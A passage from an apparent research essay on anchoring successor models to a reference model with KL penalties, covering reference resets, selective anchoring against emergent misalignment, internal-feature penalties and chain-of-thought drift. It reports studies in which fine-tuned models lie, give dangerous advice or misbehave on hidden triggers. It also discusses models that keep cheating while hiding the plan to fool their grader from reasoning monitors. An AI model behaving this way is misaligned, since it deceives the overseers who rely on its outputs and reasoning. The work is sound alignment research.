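Limited training data can also justify a penalty. *CoTrace* (2026) uses TMax's training code but sets β to 0.01 to steady updates based on only a few hundred attempts, after which the model returns to a loop that also revises the software around it. TMax's runs used far more attempts per step. An AI lab has much more data than either project, so this reason will probably matter less for a frontier model than for a university project.

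There is also evidence that RL tends to stay near the starting model without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that this happens because RL learns from the model's own outputs. Dymetman's filtered model suggests how. If a model samples its own answers and reinforces only the correct ones, one full round produces exactly the filtered model, which is the perfectly accurate model closest to the start. But Dymetman also points out that the reward alone gives no reason to prefer that model to one that repeats a single correct answer. Any tendency to stay close therefore comes from the training procedure, and small samples, long runs or memorisation can weaken it.

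Even if the tendency is reliable, it keeps a model close only to the point where that run began, not to the original model.

### Moving the reference to recover the gains

A developer can keep the stability of a penalty without limiting the model's improvement by resetting the reference. *Scaling Up RL* found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss during training, leaving the model little room to improve. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. After one reset, coding scores recovered from a sharp decline. Over eight successive runs, the model improved on its starting point by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

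It is unclear why the penalty dominated, because β was only 0.0001. At that weight, a response would have to be 10,000 nats from the reference to cancel a reward of 1, which is more than one nat for every token of the 8,096-token context the team used at first. The team did see spikes in the KL, which may explain the penalty's effect. The gains can't be credited to the new reference alone, because between runs the team also added training data, penalised answers that failed to stop, doubled the number of attempts per problem and lengthened the context.

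Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect better. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and, as their measure of true quality, counted how often an 8-billion-parameter reward model preferred the trained model's summary to one from the dataset. GRPO in the table is a common form of RL that compares several answers to the same prompt. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced, is DPO in which developers regularly replace the reference model with the current one.

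| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

With RL, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. TR-DPO gained a point or two over DPO on the Qwen models and lost about as much on the Pythia ones. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one, and Gorbatovski and colleagues designed TR-DPO to prevent this. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets help RL instead by limiting exploitation of the reward model, which DPO doesn't have.

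The gains were also less general than the summaries suggest. On a second dataset of everyday instructions, resets beat the fixed penalty by half a point on one model but lost to it by half a point and 3.6 points on the other two.

As the earlier algebra showed, the best model after several resets is the same one that a single run against the original reference would produce with a proportionally weaker penalty. In experiments, however, Ackermann and colleagues could not get the same gains by lowering β. No constant β matched the resets. Dividing β by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third and so on, with the original model as the reference throughout, did clearly better than a constant β but still fell short of the resets.

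They explain the gap by what happens late in each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the trained model's current outputs. The penalty towards the latest snapshot then keeps the next stage near outputs that the reward model scores accurately, which a weaker penalty towards the original doesn't do. The benefit therefore takes many extra training steps. The runs with resets also used a much stronger penalty at each stage. For the smaller Pythia model, they searched β values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without.

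Each stage keeps the model close to a reference, but the reference changes between stages. Resetting it improved summaries because the reward model was mostly right about summaries, and the same resets would let a model move just as far towards a mistaken reward. The resets recover capability by giving up the fixed reference that an anchor is meant to provide.

The split penalty described earlier, strong towards a recent snapshot and weak towards the original, might keep most of the gains and still limit drift, but nobody seems to have tested it on language models. An older method, Elastic Reset, also keeps using the original model, but in a different way. It keeps a running average of the model's weights, periodically replaces the model with that average, and then restarts the average, but not the model, from the original weights.

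### How far superhuman ability lies from human text

The anchor would limit capability less in the long run if superhuman abilities turned out to lie close to human writing. This view has some support. Dymetman reads the evidence on diversity as a sign that RL on verifiable rewards mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, and adds few new ones. The anchor does little to prevent such gains. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a penalty with β at 0.1 still lets the successor solve it 96% of the time.

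Some superhuman abilities also may not look unusual in text. An agent that tests a thousand ideas overnight and checks each one carefully might write only what a patient expert would. KL divergence compares what models write, not how fast they work or how many copies are running. Long reasoning helps in the same way, because a model that can check its work and try again doesn't need as high a chance of success on each attempt.

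This breaks down when a solution depends on a long series of good choices that retrying is unlikely to find. For example, a proof might take 100 decisions, each with ten options that would look reasonable to a mathematician but only one that leads to a proof. Every line of the proof is ordinary, yet the anchor gives the whole proof a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and producing it reliably takes a divergence of about 230 nats. With a reward of 1, β would have to be below about 0.0043 for the model to find the proof more than half the time. At that setting, a reward error of 0.01 in favour of flattery would make the successor in the poem example flatter more than half the time.

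Most real problems are more forgiving than this example because they usually have several solutions and let a solver notice mistakes. But the example shows that a result can be far from human text overall even when every step is close to it. The same is true of a long plan that ends badly but consists of ordinary steps.

A more capable base model would reduce the divergence needed, up to a point. If a larger model trained on the same text gave a difficult answer a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in a billion, the divergence needed would fall from 20.7 nats to 6.9. The improvement is limited because base models are trained to predict what people write. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would give a near-zero probability to a proof that no person could find, because that is roughly the probability that a person would write it.

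Cohen and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposal, and their pessimistic imitator would probably make it stricter than an ordinary base model does. If even one of the imitator's remaining hypotheses about people assigns zero probability to a superhuman proof, no reward is large enough to train a model to produce it. The imitator can still ask a person for help, but by assumption no person could have found the proof.

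## Anchoring only the behaviour that matters for values

Penalising every difference from the anchor holds back useful skills along with faults, so a narrower proposal is to penalise only differences in behaviour that expresses values. The developer collects prompts that call for honesty or restraint, penalises differences between the successor and the anchor on those prompts alone, and lets the reward shape everything else. In a second version, the penalty applies to chosen features inside the network instead of to its outputs.

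In theory, a penalty on chosen prompts protects only those prompts. The penalised objective is an average over prompts, and each prompt's share depends only on the model's answers to that prompt, so the objective can be maximised separately for each one. Suppose the developer in the poem example anchors questions about poems with β at 0.5 but leaves questions about business plans free, and the proxy reward favours flattery in both. The best model then flatters 45% of the poets and all the entrepreneurs. Real networks don't learn each prompt separately, because the same weights produce all the answers. Selective anchoring therefore depends on good behaviour spreading from the anchored prompts to the others.

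### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested the idea mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, who named the effect, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

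The effect is less reliable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. It also appeared late in training, and models stopped at the last checkpoint before the misalignment kept 93% of the coding skill on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover from misalignment after a few good examples, but the quick recovery disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the responses. Most tests of penalties use bad medical, legal or financial advice instead of insecure code, because bad advice has a stronger effect on small models.

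### A penalty on a few hundred prompts

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, July 2025) compared seven ways to stop a model from applying a narrow lesson more widely. In the first setting, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on every other subject. The harmful advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one context but dangerous in others. They had only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers with which to prevent the harmful behaviour from spreading.

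In the second setting, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, some users asked for the answer and others proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. No user proposed a wrong answer, so every reply to a proposed answer agreed with the user. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm users' mistakes, even about capital cities and medicine. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting people who had named the wrong capital.

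Mixing the protective examples into the training data did not prevent the misbehaviour. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the task. Penalising KL divergence from the starting model on only the protective examples gave a better trade-off and beat several more complex methods. In the medical setting, it tied with DPO for the best result. In the mathematical setting, the best method removed any part of each update that would change the model's behaviour on the protective examples, though the results varied widely across six runs. Every method still gave up some task performance to gain protection.

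The penalty and ordinary training on the same examples both pull the model towards good answers, but the penalty worked better. This is probably because ordinary training shows the model one answer per prompt, and a model can memorise 300 answers. The penalty compares the full list of probabilities at every token, so it also preserves what the starting model would have said in slightly different words.

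The protection was narrow. In the mathematical setting, only corrections of wrong divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong divisors, and corrections about capitals did not. Azarbal and colleagues tested this further with an artificial task, in which Gemma learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. They then reversed the rule only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy in the unchanged categories fell to zero. Adding one food word with the old rule restored accuracy for that word but for few others. Adding five words from one category restored some accuracy in other categories too, but words for negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to the changed ones, recovered slowly.

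An anchor would therefore need its prompts close to whatever the successor is learning. That is also where the penalty obstructs learning most.

### When the penalty covers the new task

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the extreme case, a KL penalty on the training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers and measured both broad misbehaviour, which occurs on general questions, and narrow misbehaviour, the harmful habit in the training data that a good defence should leave alone.

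| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, KL penalty | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misbehaviour on every dataset, but it also prevented a third to two-thirds of the narrow learning. Each figure comes from a single run.

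The penalty affected harmless tasks unevenly. In a test where arithmetic signs swapped meanings, models without the penalty solved 30% to 38% of the problems, and models with it solved 1% or fewer. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it, a small gap on only 100 test problems. On questions in Faroese, which the starting model couldn't answer at all, the model with the penalty scored slightly higher (44.6%) than the model without it (41.6%).

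The Faroese result suggests that a penalty need not prevent a model from learning an unfamiliar language, although the earlier Yoruba example might imply that it would. This may be because the reference model spreads its probability over many continuations in Faroese, but is confident about what a plus sign means. If so, an anchor would hinder successors most where the reference model's predictions are confident but out of date.

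The best defence in this study was mixing selected ordinary instruction data into training, rather than adding a penalty. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much less well than the aligned model did. They dropped the refusals and mixed in the rest, at 5% of the size of the training set. Broad misbehaviour fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, while the narrow behaviour stayed within about 1.5 points of its level without any defence. Even randomly chosen examples helped considerably, which conflicts with Azarbal's result for plain mixing. The choice of examples may explain the difference, since Azarbal's group also found that more varied protective data worked better.

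### Penalising internal features

A penalty on internal features can be narrower still. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. They looked for features whose activity differed between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy they had misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They kept twenty features that made the normal model misbehave when raised and made the misaligned copy behave better when lowered.

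During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the same text, and the penalty for each feature linked to misbehaviour is

(activity in the new model − activity in the frozen model)²

whenever the new model's activity is higher, and zero otherwise. For the few features that are less active in misaligned models, the rule works the other way round. Unlike a KL penalty, this one-sided penalty would let a successor lose the anchor's human faults at no cost.

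At one setting, averaged over six domains, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. The twenty features came from the financial data alone but also worked in the other domains. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that the method balanced safety and task performance better than a KL penalty did.

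Misalignment returned after several passes through the training data, even under a strong penalty. It still returned when the experimenters froze all the layers after the penalised one, so changes to those layers were not needed for it. Replacing the activity in the penalised layer with that of the original model removed the misbehaviour, so the harmful signal was already present there in a form the penalty did not cover. A new search of the same layer found more features that could produce misbehaviour, and penalising both sets of features kept the rate of misbehaviour lower.

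This weakness is more serious for a line of successors than the loss in performance, because every generation adds training. The developer would have to keep finding new features, and the search starts from a model already known to be misaligned. Azarbal and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer training with a KL penalty improved the trade-off. The penalty compared outputs, so the model could not satisfy it by producing the same output through other features.

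### The choice of reference model

In all three studies, the reference was the assistant that fine-tuning started from, not a model fresh from pretraining. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call their frozen model the "base model", but it is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The results therefore show that a penalty can keep an assistant close to its own earlier behaviour for one round of training.

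A base model may not work as well. One explanation of emergent misalignment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that post-training added. In support, Schreiber and Goldstein cite a cosine similarity of 0.90 between a direction in the activity of misaligned models and one in the base model's, where 1 would mean the same direction. If misalignment is partly a return towards the base model, a penalty for moving away from it would not prevent misalignment and might encourage it.

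However, training can also worsen the values that base models express. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base on insecure code and asked them to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In one of two runs, each model scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, by 2.3 and 1.0 points respectively on a ten-point scale. Anchoring to a reference model that had not been trained on the insecure code could have pushed against that change.

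*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, in a few narrow areas such as advice to vulnerable users, and was not broadly malicious. Decent behaviour therefore doesn't depend entirely on safety training. But that model was still a post-trained assistant, and an o3-mini that had never learned to refuse became much more misaligned during reinforcement learning (RL) than the safety-trained o3-mini. A model's starting point seems to matter more in RL, which is how developers would train most successors.

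A base model could be a reasonable reference for prompts about how people treat each other, because human writing contains a great deal of good judgment about this. The developer could have people read the anchor's answers first and keep only the prompts whose answers they approve of. The base model is a poor guide to how an AI should act under supervision, since its expectations come from stories and speculation about AI. For those prompts, the developer might instead use a frozen copy of the first assistant in the line. This would also limit drift, but the reference would then include that assistant's developer's choices and any mistakes in them.

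A developer could also require that a successor not activate features linked to misalignment more than the base model does. Wang's group found one such feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that strongly controlled misalignment in the later assistants. They had trained their autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. The requirement works directly only if the successor and the base model share a network. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to repeat their search, with a different autoencoder, for each of the other two models they tried.

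### Situations that no prompt covers

Training on even a well-chosen set of prompts may teach a model to behave well only on similar prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. With a system prompt instructing it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples did not remove this kind of trigger from a model first fine-tuned on flawed code alone.

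A subtler case used recipes, with poison in the fish recipes and none in the others. The model trained on them gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An anchor whose prompts included no fish would have missed the misalignment, and its penalty would have been near zero.

Dubiński's group did not test a KL penalty, which might behave differently from extra data. But the objective allows the same outcome, as in the poem and business-plan example, because a model that matches the anchor on every chosen prompt and misbehaves elsewhere incurs no penalty. If a cue occurs in one of every 10,000 real conversations, a random set of 300 anchored prompts has only about a 3% chance of including it.

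Two methods could help developers choose better prompts for anchoring. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked with activity from the pretrained model as well as from the assistant. A developer could therefore rank a large pool of prompts by predicted risk and anchor the riskiest ones. Kaczér's selection method could also help by finding the examples on which deliberately misaligned models differ most from a good one. Both methods have been tried on kinds of failure that researchers already knew how to produce.

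For a situation that no earlier model has faced, the developer could look for an older human equivalent. The training data of an anchor from 2022 contains little about a hundred software agents dividing up a task and one of them hiding a mistake, but it contains many accounts of employees doing the same. The developer could anchor the successor on the office version and leave the agents' version unanchored. Whether honesty would then carry over is uncertain, because in the experiments with code, the format of the prompt determined whether the model misbehaved. People would have to test the successor in the new format, on cases kept out of the anchored set.

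The KL penalty also has to stay on throughout post-training. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which misalignment spread after only a little training without it. If a successor goes through ten stages of post-training, leaving the penalty out of one could undo its effect in the others.

### Keeping written reasoning in human language

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring programs read it for signs of deception or cheating. The reward in RL usually depends only on the final answer, so a private shorthand that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as clear prose. A developer might therefore anchor the language of the reasoning but not the answers.

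*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several signs that this shorthand already exists. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages improved readability but lowered performance. Jose (2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes write passages that people can't follow, and that removing these passages made the answers considerably worse. Milder drift appears in ordinary use. The paper cites a sentence from Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

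One paper defines drift as the forward KL divergence from human language to the model, covering both the reasoning and the answer. It proves that supervised training on worked examples keeps this drift below a finite limit, whereas RL on final answers doesn't. It also proves that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The last theorem implies less about readability than it may seem to, because drift can come entirely from making fewer mistakes. The best possible model puts all its probability on one answer, which makes its drift, measured by forward KL, infinite. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do both when right and when wrong, but is right more often. Its drift is 0.14 nats at 99% accuracy and 0.37 at 99.9%, and becomes infinite only at perfect accuracy.

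Sullivan and Koller reply, in effect, that human reasoning is mostly wrong on problems people usually fail, so a model that kept this reasoning and still answered correctly would be using the words in a new sense. But a model could instead write the rare correct human reasoning more often. If people solve the problem 1% of the time, a model that does this and is right 99% of the time drifts by 4.5 nats and remains readable. Their argument is stronger for problems that no person can solve.

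The experiments used three small base models, trained on school maths problems by RL and by supervised training on worked solutions. Readability was measured by cutting off the reasoning at ten points and having three other small models guess the final answer from the part they saw, without the question. The legibility score in the table is the gap between the two training methods, and a negative value means that the RL reasoning was harder to follow.

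| Model | Accuracy before | After RL | After supervised training | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Before RL, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterwards, and its reasoning stayed as readable as the supervised version's. Llama and Gemma had to learn new abilities, and their reasoning became less readable. The pattern held when the researchers compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. It fits their hypothesis that drift accompanies new abilities, but the evidence is limited to three models and one dataset, and the readers were themselves small models. Reasoning may also score well on the guessing test because it states its answer early. No run included a cap on drift, so the experiments do not show what would be lost by adding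 an anchor.

Llama and Gemma runs that differed only in their random seed were also worse at following each other's reasoning after RL than after supervised training. This matters because a developer might rely on one model to read the reasoning of its successor. If each run drifts in its own direction, a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that the earlier model can follow the later one's reasoning.

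*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives evidence in the other direction. During its RL runs, responses became more likely under the base model over time, as if training were concentrating on outputs that were already likely. This agrees with the Qwen result, so RL may cause little drift on familiar problems and more on new ones.

How much an anchor on reasoning lowers performance depends on why the model's language changes. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought*, a forum post, lists possible causes, including a better language for the task, accidental by-products of training, natural drift and deliberate concealment. A small penalty should remove accidental changes with little loss of performance, since the reward doesn't favour them. If the strange words help the model think, as Jose's result suggests some do, removing them will lower its performance unless it learns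 to reason as well in ordinary language.

Penalising the reasoning could also hide evidence of cheating from the developer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments in which developers penalised bad reasoning during RL, and the models kept cheating while their reasoning looked harmless. An anchor could have the same effect. An old base model would give a low probability to a passage in which an AI plans to fool its grader, so the successor could reduce its penalty by leaving out the plan and cheating anyway.

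The developer can avoid this by measuring the reasoning without training on it. The frozen anchor scores a sample of the reasoning from each generation, and people read the passages it rates least likely. This would catch invented words and broken grammar but miss familiar words with new meanings. Sullivan and Koller describe a model that confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, in otherwise ordinary sentences. To catch that, a reader has to try to follow the argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets a standard for this by measuring whether a typical person could follow the reasoning without help and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer.
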